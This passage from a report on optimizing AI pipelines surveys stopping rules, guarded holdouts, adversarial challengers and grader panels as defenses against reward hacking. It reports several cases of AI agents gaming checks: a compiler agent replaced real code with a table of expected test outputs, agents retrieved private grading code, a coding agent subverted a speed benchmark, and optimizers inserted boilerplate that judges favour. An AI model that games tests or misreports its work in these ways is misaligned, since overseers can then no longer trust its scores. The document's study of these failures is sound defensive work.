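The closest evidence for pipelines comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by Weco AI, which develops agents for optimizing code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) include this earlier study of theirs as an appendix to *SpecBench*. Agents revised code for 100 steps while seeing only a proxy score. Some tasks were to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the real measure was the speed of a full training run that used it. Other tasks were algorithm problems, with a few test cases as the proxy and the full set as the real measure. Agents improved the proxy but not the real measure in 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of algorithm runs.

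The gap between proxy gains and real gains widened as the search went on. After 10 steps, the share of kernel tasks with a proxy gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. This doesn't prove that quality fell, because the study also counted runs in which the real result simply failed to improve. The later steps may therefore have wasted money more often than they lowered quality.

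In a clearer case of damage from the main *SpecBench* study, an agent had to write a C compiler. It produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it produced a 2,900-line table of expected outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table. If the search had ended before the agent produced the table, it would have kept the real compiler.

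But a longer search doesn't always lead to more hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), also from Weco, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran a 100-step search over the code of a research agent. The agent saw one set of scores while it worked, and the outer search kept a change only if it improved a different score that the agent never saw. On separate kernel tasks, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. This was one run, checked on 38 cases, so the evidence is modest. Still, stopping the search after 10 steps would have missed five of the seven improvements it accepted.

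### Rules for when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule for developers who can say how wrong the proxy might be. They describe an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function then becomes a direction in which behavior can move, and the proxy's error becomes the angle between its direction and the true reward's. If that angle is at most θ, training should stop before the first step for which

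proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector

At first, training can move almost straight in the proxy's direction, so the left side is large. Later, the limits of what is possible force it to turn, and each unit of movement raises the proxy score by less. Once the left side falls below the threshold, further training would lower the score on at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, and that function could be the true one. With θ = 30°, training stops when a unit of movement gains less than half of the maximum possible.

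Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimization when any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the developer sets θ too low, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

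A company tuning a pipeline has no ready way to measure the distance or the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive judgments of the true reward, such as those of experts. A company that has such judgments could also use them to choose the stopping point directly, which is how HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, works:

1. Collect a sample of outputs and give each one a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use throughout.
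2. Replace each proxy score with its rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. For each strength of selection, work out how likely the rule is to pick each rank, and from that the average true score.
4. Choose the strength at which further selection stops raising that average.

In best-of-n, the selected output's rank u has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so one set of scored outputs is enough to estimate the result for every n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows.

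Suppose the 1,000 versions of the ticket service are ranked by score. True quality rises evenly from 0 to 0.99 across the 990 ordinary versions, and the 10 exploits at the top are worth nothing. The average quality of the best of n is then about

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.81 for 10 and 0.36 for 100, and no other number does better than 10.

To find that answer, the company needs a sample that contains exploits and a second score that detects them. A random sample of 100 versions would contain no exploits 37% of the time, and the method would then set no stopping point. The calibration also assumes a fixed source of candidates, so it would go out of date as the proposer learned from earlier rounds.

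Another option is to keep checking during the search. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ends a training run when the score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best earlier version. In simulations, this caught 99% of the runs that were exploiting their reward and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. However, the researchers had built a peak into every exploiting run, so the test favored the rule. The checks also had to be frequent. When they came only after every 30% of a run, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computing.

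### Why a flat score is a poor signal

A plateau in the proxy score is an unreliable signal to stop, although watching for one requires no extra measurement. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, quality peaked while the proxy was still climbing, so a team waiting for a plateau would have stopped too late. In the *EvalStop* simulations, exploiting and healthy runs leveled off at about the same point, so a rule based on a plateau in training loss caught only 38% of the exploiting runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

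The score may also level off because the search has found the best available exploit. If no candidate can beat the hidden link's 0.93, a plateau rule will end the search and select the link. More sophisticated rules can have the same weakness. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) develops rules for stopping once the search is close to the best value of the function being optimized. If that function is the proxy score, the hidden link meets this standard because no candidate scores higher.

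The proposer is also an unreliable judge of its own progress. In the earlier Weco study, some agents reviewed their search for signs of reward hacking whenever the proxy score improved, but the review gave them no new test results. This cut the hacking rate on kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on algorithm problems the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Agents can also stop too soon. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote their reports after a single shallow pass unless an external loop made them continue.

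A good stopping rule therefore needs a measure that the search doesn't optimize. For the ticket service, this could be a regular round of phone calls to customers. The results must not influence which pipeline is selected, even indirectly, and a company that reruns the search until the calls go well is selecting on them.

### When there is no peak

Some imperfect scores never cause quality to decline as selection gets heavier, so stopping early only gives up improvement. Wahi gives the example of a grader that adds the same undeserved bonus to every output. The grader still ranks the outputs correctly, so heavier selection keeps helping. Gao and colleagues show that purely regressional error also causes no decline when quality and noise are both normally distributed.

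Khalaf and colleagues describe two other possibilities. Quality may fall from the start, as it did with Wahi's grader that overrated the most common output. Or quality may fall at first and rise later, in which case a rule that stops the search after two bad evaluations could stop it when quality is near its lowest.

A smaller gain on new tasks than in validation doesn't prove that the search went on too long. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimizer chose a prompt using only 24 tasks. On 500 tasks about other topics, that prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than in validation. Some of the validation gain was luck, but the chosen prompt was still much better than the original.

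### Overtuning

Searches over a model's settings provide larger samples. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as how much worse the current winner does on new data than the best earlier winner. It then divides this loss by the search's largest improvement over its starting point. If the original ticket service solves 60% of new problems, an early winner 70% and the final winner 68%, the search has lost a fifth of its best gain. A ratio above 1 means the company would have been better off not searching.

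Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed results from several large studies, leaving out runs that never improved noticeably. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, while about 10% ended up worse than where they started. In a closer analysis of one study, longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect leveled off. Early stopping reduced the loss only slightly, perhaps because it sometimes ended the search before a better setting turned up. More data and repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data, helped more. The comparison is a little unfair to early stopping, which they could test only on runs that already used cross-validation and so had less overtuning to prevent. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overtuning may become visible only after a search has tried many settings, and that researchers haven't agreed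 on a remedy.

Scoring candidates on more tickets would reduce overtuning but wouldn't expose the hidden link. Stopping early makes the search less likely to find such an exploit, but only if exploits are rare among the early candidates. If a capable coding agent proposes the hidden link in its first round, stopping early can't prevent it.

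## Testing on tasks the search has never seen

A company can let the search run as long as it likes, rather than ending it early, if it protects the test. It sets aside some tickets as held-out tasks, keeps them away from the optimizer, and scores the finished pipeline on them once. Statisticians usually recommend this approach, and its main advantage is that it doesn't restrict the search. The design space can include any code, the proposer can be any coding agent, and nobody has to understand why a candidate scored well. The test is still fair because the held-out tickets had no influence on which candidate was chosen.

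### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose each task gives a score from 0 to 1, and the company draws n held-out tasks at random from the kind of tickets it receives. For one candidate, the chance that its average score on those tasks differs from its true average by τ or more is at most

2e^(−2τ²n)

If the company tests m candidates, all fixed before the test, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most m times as large. Setting this to 5% gives the error that the company should allow for:

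τ = √(ln(40m)/(2n))

| Candidates fixed in advance | Error with 500 tasks | Error with 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 35 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 39 points |
| 1 million | 13 points | 51 points |

Testing more candidates widens the margin of error only slightly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of their number. The number of tasks matters much more. These are worst-case figures, and comparing two pipelines on the same tasks is often more precise. But a company with 34 held-out tickets and 100 candidates can't rely on a 20-point lead.

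### When results feed back into the search

The formula assumes that nobody chose a candidate after seeing how earlier ones did on the held-out tasks. A pipeline optimizer that can see those results breaks this assumption, because each round builds on the last. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) began the formal study of this problem, known as adaptive data analysis. For candidates fixed in advance, the number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 1,000 requires about 28% more tasks. When the search sees exact average scores and adapts to them, the number of tasks needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, and the same increase could require ten times as many tasks.

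To see why, suppose the company has 1,000 optional lines for the drafter's prompt, none of which helps on average. It tests each line on the same 500 held-out tickets, and adds the roughly half that appear to help slightly. Each line's apparent benefit is luck with those tickets. If the effects add up, the combined prompt scores much better on the held-out tickets but no better on new ones. The company looked at the results only once before building the final prompt, but Dwork and colleagues point out that a single round of adaptation is enough to cause serious errors.

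Test examples can also leak into the search directly. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested a prompt optimizer with and without test examples as feedback. Accuracy was 95.3% with the examples and 73.4% without them. They also note that the published report on another optimizer, Trace2Policy, describes a refinement round that used errors on held-out examples.

### Revealing less of the holdout

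Collecting fresh tickets for every round would solve the problem, but it is expensive. A second paper from the same group, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), describes a reusable holdout, which limits how much the search learns each time it asks for a score. The algorithm, called Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The company sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for how many times the algorithm may reveal a held-out score.
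2. The search submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training tasks and on the held-out tasks.
3. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than that.
4. If they don't, it returns the training score. The search could already work that out, so it learns only that the two scores are close.
5. If they do, it returns the held-out score with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
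6. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record affects what an analysis reveals. If no single ticket noticeably affects the answers, the search can't use the answers to fit itself to individual tickets.

Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of candidates can be exponential in the number of held-out tasks. The budget, which limits how many candidates may overfit the training tasks, can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of held-out tasks.

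Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on synthetic data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose attributes. When the analyst could consult the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

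The proof's constants are too conservative to use directly, as its authors acknowledge. For 100 candidates, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, they would require about 14 million held-out tasks. The experiment used settings that the proof doesn't cover. Pipeline tests often have a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, so a company using Thresholdout would be relying on the general idea, not the theorem.

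Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose telling the search only whether each candidate passed. Suppose the company will deploy the first candidate that solves at least 75% of 500 held-out tickets, and the search gets no other information about those tickets. Until a candidate passes, every answer is "fail". The search could have produced the same list of candidates by assuming failure each time, so the list is effectively fixed in advance and the simple formula applies again. If the search submits at most 100 candidates, the company can be 95% confident that a passing candidate's true success rate is at least 66%. The method works only if the search stops after one or a few successes, because each pass gives it information that it couldn't have assumed in advance.

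The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed in 2015 for competition leaderboards, reveals somewhat more. It publishes a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. A competitor therefore can't collect small lucky gains one at a time. This would suit a pipeline search that needs feedback only on whether the best candidate has improved. However, the guaranteed error shrinks with roughly the cube root of the number of test cases, which is slower than the square root in the simple formula.

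### Less overfitting than expected

In their first paper, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle, a site that runs prediction competitions, as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. Throughout a competition, entrants see their scores on one test set, and the organizers then use a second test set, only once, to decide the result.

Later evidence was more reassuring. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores across more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones. This suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, not because years of reuse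 had produced false progress.

Two things probably help explain the puzzle. ImageNet researchers usually tested on 50,000 images, and with that many, the formula gives an error of less than one point for 100 fixed candidates. The worst case also requires somebody to combine lucky results systematically, while most researchers were trying ideas they had other reasons to believe in. Neither gives much reassurance about a pipeline search, which may have only a few dozen tasks and keeps whatever scores well.

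### Guarded tests in 2026

The clearest current example of a guarded test is *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for optimizers. It gives an optimizer a simple harness to improve and divides the tasks into three sets. The optimizer receives individual results and full run records for the development tasks, but only an average score for the validation tasks. It can't access the test tasks, which a separate server runs only after the optimizer has named its final candidate. The optimizer's workspace contains neither the held-out data nor the credentials for running the models, so the restriction doesn't depend on the optimizer following instructions.

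The third set is necessary because hiding a score from the proposer doesn't help if the outer search still selects on it, as Weco's search over a research agent did. Ursekar and colleagues scored 111 runs, and in most of them the submitted harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. They can't tell how much of the drop came from overfitting rather than differences between the two sets of tasks. They describe the benchmark as resistant to hacking but not immune to it, since repeated feedback from a fixed evaluation may still reward tricks that work only on that evaluation. Keeping the grader private is also hard, and OpenAI says some of its own agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026.

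It seems sensible to give the optimizer detailed feedback on development tasks and keep the other tasks hidden from it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* compared an optimizer that received separate comments on each aspect of a report with one that received a single number. On 120 new tasks, the first optimizer's prompts gained 0.075 on average, while the second's lost 0.021. Each optimizer was run only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

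The paper's main experiment, with its 500 test tasks, also shows how misleading a small validation set can be. The winning prompt gained 0.202 in validation but only 0.079 on the test. The way the optimizer selected the prompt is a likelier cause of this gap than the answer key to training questions that made up nearly half of it. Even on those training questions, the prompt gained only 0.090, so the answer key seems to have added nothing. The optimizer chose the best of seven candidates on 24 tasks with a noisy judge, and the formula allows an error of 34 points in that situation, even for candidates fixed in advance. Across three runs of the optimizer, the gap between validation and test gains varied from 0.034 to 0.160.

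Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller shortfall across 17 tuned prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on held-out tests. Of the 12 prompts that improved in validation, three did worse on the test, each by one question.

In their results on 49 legal questions, one tuned prompt corrected eight answers and broke nine, so accuracy barely changed even though a third of the outcomes did. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a company that looks only at the held-out average might not notice that the new pipeline fails customers the old one helped.

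After a light search, a pipeline may perform almost as well on held-out data as on the data used for tuning. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, studied three prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries. An automated loop rewrote one prompt to reduce its disagreements with the other two, and two rounds cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Agreement among the prompts, corrected for chance, was 0.70 on both the 150 notes used for tuning and 150 held-out notes, which Murin used only once. These scores measure agreement, not accuracy, and the search had little opportunity to overfit in two rounds.

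### Exploits that every task shares

These methods help the company estimate how a pipeline will score on future tasks. They don't test whether the score measures quality, so the candidate with the hidden reopening link still passes. With 500 held-out tickets, the company might measure that candidate's score as 0.93 and be confident that the figure is right to within a few points. A larger or better-guarded holdout would only make the company more certain of this misleading score. A grader with a consistent bias causes the same problem.

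Zhu, Huang and colleagues call such features benchmark-wide shortcuts in *Bad Genius* (2026). They found a mild example in OfficeQA, a set of questions about U.S. Treasury documents. A table begins on the next line of text after 95.2% of the statements that give a unit, such as millions of dollars. A harness that tells the model to look for units just above each table would therefore do well on both the search questions and the held-out questions, but it might do badly on documents with another layout.

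Their method, CHASE, keeps the tasks and changes how the benchmark presents them. On OfficeQA it ran for three rounds, each with these steps:

1. A proposer edits the harness, using 49 of the questions.
2. A challenger, which is also a coding agent, looks for a change in presentation that removes as much of the new harness's gain as possible. It may rearrange files or reformat search results, for example, and it works on another 49 questions.
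3. Automated checks confirm that the questions, answers, evidence and scoring are the same as before.
4. The system tests the change on 24 fresh questions. If enough of the gain disappears, the change goes into an archive.
5. From then on, a harness is acceptable only if it loses no more than 5 points of its gain under every change in the archive.

At the end, CHASE picks the acceptable harness with the largest gain and tests it once on 76 sealed questions.

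The challenger tries to maximize

lost gain = [R(H) − R(H₀)] − [R′(H) − R′(H₀)]

where H is the tuned harness, H₀ is the untuned one, R is the score with the original presentation and R′ is the score with the changed one. Subtracting the untuned harness's score is important because a new format may make the questions harder for any harness.

In the first round on OfficeQA, the proposer's harness beat the untuned one by 8.2 points. The challenger then changed the format of the search results, and the same harness scored 5.1 points below the untuned one. CHASE rejected it, along with every candidate from the second round, and found an acceptable improvement in the third.

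The final comparisons included HarnessEvolve, an optimizer that checks its updates on held-out tasks. Each cell below gives accuracy with the original presentation, then with the changed one.

| Final test | Untuned harness | HarnessEvolve | CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ledgers, 208 tasks | 81.9% → 15.2% | 93.6% → 18.3% | 87.2% → 38.3% |
| OfficeQA, 76 questions | 68.0% → 64.5% | 69.3% → 67.1% | 68.9% → 68.0% |
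| SWE-Bench Pro, 21 coding tasks | 56.2% → 57.1% | 64.8% → 61.0% | 67.6% → 67.6% |

The synthetic ledgers provide the strongest evidence because Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves and could remove them all. HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the untuned harness with the shortcuts in place, but only 3.0 without them. A company that relied on ordinary held-out tasks would have chosen HarnessEvolve over CHASE. But CHASE's harness also lost more than half of its accuracy without the shortcuts, so it still relied on them even though it had passed the challenger's tests.

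The other results are less certain. The differences on OfficeQA are small, and 21 coding tasks are too few for a precise comparison. On 90 questions about a separate collection of documents, CHASE scored 30.4% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a harness's gain could depend on shortcuts, assuming that the archived changes can together remove every shortcut. On OfficeQA, the archive held the original presentation and one changed version. With 76 questions and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 68 points, so the limit is not useful in practice with so few questions.

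For the ticket service, a challenger could put a reopening button on every customer's account page and leave the emails as they are. If a candidate's lead then disappears, much of it probably came from hiding the link. This test is more informative than another 500 tickets without the button. But CHASE may change only what the task doesn't require, so someone has to decide whether the way customers reopen tickets is part of the test or part of the service. CHASE also leaves the scoring rule unchanged, so a discouraging tone that keeps customers from complaining would work just as well with the new button.

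## Using several independent graders and metrics

To catch the discouraging tone that CHASE misses, the company could add a second grader that uses different evidence, such as whether customers phone about the same problem a few days later. A cold email may stop people from replying, but some of them will phone instead. More generally, an exploit relies on a flaw in a particular grader, so it should fail with a grader that doesn't share the flaw.

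### Combining the scores

Suppose the company uses three graders: the share of tickets that stay closed, a language model that checks whether each reply solves the problem, and the share of customers who don't phone about the same problem. The candidate that hides the link does so with a long, warm signature, which the language model rates highly.

| Candidate | Stays closed | Model judge | No phone call | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the spread |
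|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pipeline | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Better retrieval | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Hidden reopening link | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The mean selects the hidden link because high scores from two graders outweigh a low one from the third. The minimum selects better retrieval, as does the last column, which penalizes disagreement by subtracting half the gap between a candidate's highest and lowest scores. A veto also removes the hidden link: the company rejects any candidate that scores below a set level with any grader, say 0.75, and ranks the rest by any method.

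The more cautious rules have drawbacks. Taking the minimum works only if the scores are on comparable scales, because otherwise the harshest grader's score determines the result. A penalty for disagreement lowers the score of a real improvement that only one grader can detect. Vetoes reject some good candidates by mistake. If three graders each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates, independently of one another, together they will veto about 27% of them. A company whose search turns up plenty of good candidates can usually accept that loss.

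### What independence is worth

Suppose each of three graders misses an exploit 20% of the time, and any of them can veto a candidate. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If their errors always coincide, all three miss it 20% of the time, the same as one grader alone.

Real graders fall somewhere in between. In the simplest model, all three give the same verdict with probability ρ and otherwise judge separately. The correlation between any two graders' errors is then ρ, and the chance that all three miss the exploit is

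0.2ρ + 0.008(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.4 this is about 8.5%, more than ten times the figure for independent graders.

A search also gets many attempts. If it produces 10 different exploits, a single grader misses at least one of them 89% of the time. With three independent graders, at least one exploit gets past all three 8% of the time. That figure rises to 55% if the search produces 100 exploits, so the search still needs to be limited even when the graders are fully independent.

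Statisticians express the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, no number of graders is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

### Language models make the same mistakes

The first experiments used reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a model's outputs. Coste and colleagues (2023) used synthetic preference labels and argued that combining several reward models effectively reduces reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and concluded more cautiously that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because several real exploits still worked against them. They tested ensembles whose members differed in both pretraining and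 fine-tuning, and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Models that share their pretraining probably share many of the features they use to score outputs, so a flaw in those features affects them all.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 349 models on one leaderboard, found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

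Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Disagreement among the people explained little of the gap between the actual and simulated panels, and smarter ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of it.

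Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, 12% of exploits would get past all three graders in the earlier example, instead of 0.8%.

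Small open-weight judges made errors largely independently of frontier judges, with a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But these weaker judges also made more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel.

Shared errors can also make an optimizer accept a change that made no real difference. If ten judges each compare two pipelines on 100 tasks, their 1,000 votes are not independent when the judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons, treating the votes as independent produced a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each task once.

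Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product labels for online shops. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. That may not hold everywhere, since Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage on one of their two main datasets.

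A majority vote also discards some correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A veto would act on a lone correct objection, but also on every mistaken one.

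A grader can also share errors with the system it grades. Wahi notes that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models acting as judges favor their own output. If the ticket service used one model to both draft and judge replies, a search could raise the score by making the replies sound more like that model. Using a judge from a different model family is a simple precaution, though the correlations across families suggest that it won't fully remove the bias.

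### Optimizing against a panel

Most of these studies measured errors on a fixed set of questions. A search favors candidates that the graders overrate, so errors that are rare in an ordinary test can determine which candidate it selects.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* by training a small model on school mathematics. The model acted as its own grader, and the reward was the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and state that it was the only logical conclusion.

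They then added three graders from other model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. They averaged the logarithms of the graders' probabilities, so a single grader that was nearly certain of "No" would have pulled the average down sharply. This rule was closer to a veto than an ordinary mean is, which makes its failure stronger evidence against panels. It failed because most of the graders accepted the same empty phrases.

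Showing the grader the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse and helped much more than the three extra graders did. A company could similarly include some tickets whose correct resolution it already knows.

These experiments changed model weights. Wahi's production system found the words its judge scored highly by editing prompts alone, though a prompt search might take longer to find such phrases.

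### Mechanical vetoes and an impossible test

That system checked contract clauses against company policy and scored each answer on several metrics, including whether the agent had correctly identified a violation and whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge favored, which raised the share of accepted explanations without improving precision at finding defects.

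Here a second metric exposed the exploit but might not have stopped it. Precision stayed flat, so the new prompt would have passed a rule that no other metric may fall. Requiring precision to rise as well would have blocked the prompt, but it would also have blocked any real improvement that only made explanations clearer.

Wahi responded by letting ordinary software reject a patch even if the reviewing model approves it. Two of the four checks are the caps on edits and new examples already described. The third looks for instructions for the agent to read files, browse or run commands. The fourth applies the patch provisionally to confirm that the prompt still loads and the required output format hasn't changed.

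Persuasive wording can't affect a program that counts edits, so these checks are much more independent of the reviewing model than another language model would be. They also use almost no compute, while rerunning the largest test suite used about 45 million tokens. But they cover very little, and the boilerplate could have passed all four because it needed only a short instruction and no tools.

Graders that look independent may also rely on the same faulty data. A bug in Wahi's system recorded some clauses as acceptable when human reviewers had said they weren't. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, but the judge marked its answer wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Adding more judges that used the same labels probably wouldn't have prevented this.

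Wahi's other safeguard is to plant test cases with wrong reference answers that no sensible reading would produce. The first such case was an accident. One of the 47 cases in a contract test had a reference answer that called a period in a standard preamble a fatal violation, and it exposed the agents that had passed the whole test by reading stored answers. The ticket service could include a ticket whose official answer cites a help page that doesn't exist, and investigate any pipeline that cites it.

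In the later framework paper, Wahi adds that a pass is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating, because a bug in the grader could also cause it. The case must stay out of the quality score, or the search would be rewarded for passing it. A pipeline that cheats selectively could fail the case and escape notice. The case also can't detect the hidden link or the boilerplate, which work without access to the answers. The production evidence is limited, since it comes from one model family and single runs on tests of 9 to 100 cases.

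### Maximizing one metric above a threshold on another

A company can also maximize one metric and require only a minimum level on the others. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave coding agents one graphics processor and two hours to make a language model run faster. To stop them from gaining speed by damaging the model, it required the faster version to keep at least 95% of the original's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. A separate judge agent then inspected each run's files and transcript for cheating.

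One agent, running GPT-5.3 Codex, subverted the speed measurement and submitted a server that appeared to produce 118 million tokens per second. The server still answered 122 questions correctly, just above the threshold of 121.6. The original model had answered only 128, so the narrow margin doesn't show that the agent aimed for the threshold. A threshold of 96% of the original model's score would have rejected this server for its accuracy, but a slightly more accurate server with the same exploit would still have passed, because the test didn't cover how the benchmark measured speed.

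The integrity check removed 11 of 180 runs for violations, while another 23 fell below the accuracy threshold, so the two checks found different problems. In a manual audit of 50 runs, the judge agent had missed one violation and wrongly flagged none. However, it inspected runs after they ended, and it might do worse if agents could revise their work until it approved.

Thresholds have another weakness in long searches. Once a candidate is safely above the required accuracy, the search gives no credit for extra accuracy and can give it up for even a tiny gain in speed. A threshold should therefore be set at a quality level the company would accept, plus a margin for measurement error.

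### When another metric becomes another target

Adding a grader to an average can make selection worse. In the table above, the mean of the first and third graders is 0.835 for better retrieval and 0.81 for the hidden link, so the company would correctly choose better retrieval. If it adds the model judge, it would choose the hidden link instead. The new grader reduces the weight of each existing flaw, but it also gives higher scores for warm signatures, which the search can exploit.

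A veto is safer in this respect because adding another can only reduce the number of acceptable candidates. But if the new grader rejects the best honest candidates, the highest scorer left may be an exploit.

The most useful new metric gets worse when a candidate exploits the old one. The number of phone calls works well because customers who can't reopen a ticket have to contact the company some other way. Measuring whether tickets stay closed for two weeks instead of one would add little, because hiding the link raises that number too. A metric is also more useful if the proposer can't see its results, since a proposer that reads every grader's comments can learn what each one rewards. Wang and colleagues warn that graders and the systems they train can converge on shared blind spots when both keep adapting.

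Wahi recommends judging a panel by whether exploits that get past one grader also get past the others, rather than by how often the graders agree. The ticket company could build 50 pipelines with known exploits and count how many get past every grader. If none did, the company could be 95% confident that the panel misses fewer than about 6% of exploits of that kind. But the search will favor exploits that the graders miss, and those are the least likely to be among the 50.

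## Leaving the final choice to people

Graders can only catch the kinds of exploit they were built to catch. A support manager who reads an email and finds the reopening link under a long signature can see that something is odd without a metric. A company could therefore let the search find and compare candidates but have a person make the final choice.

Drexler makes the general case with the example of an engineering design system. The system discusses the job with a client, turns the conversation into a specification, then generates, simulates and scores designs. The client looks at the results and revises the request. Drexler argues that the client's involvement adds value rather than slowing the work down, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

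In a later essay, Drexler calls such an arrangement an open agency. Several generative models propose plans, other models criticize and compare them, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. The system discards most proposals. It writes out its plans where people and other components can read them, instead of keeping them hidden inside one agent. These are roles, so a single very capable model could in principle fill all of them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent summary, Drexler has people choose among the plans, while AI advisers point out problems and trade-offs.

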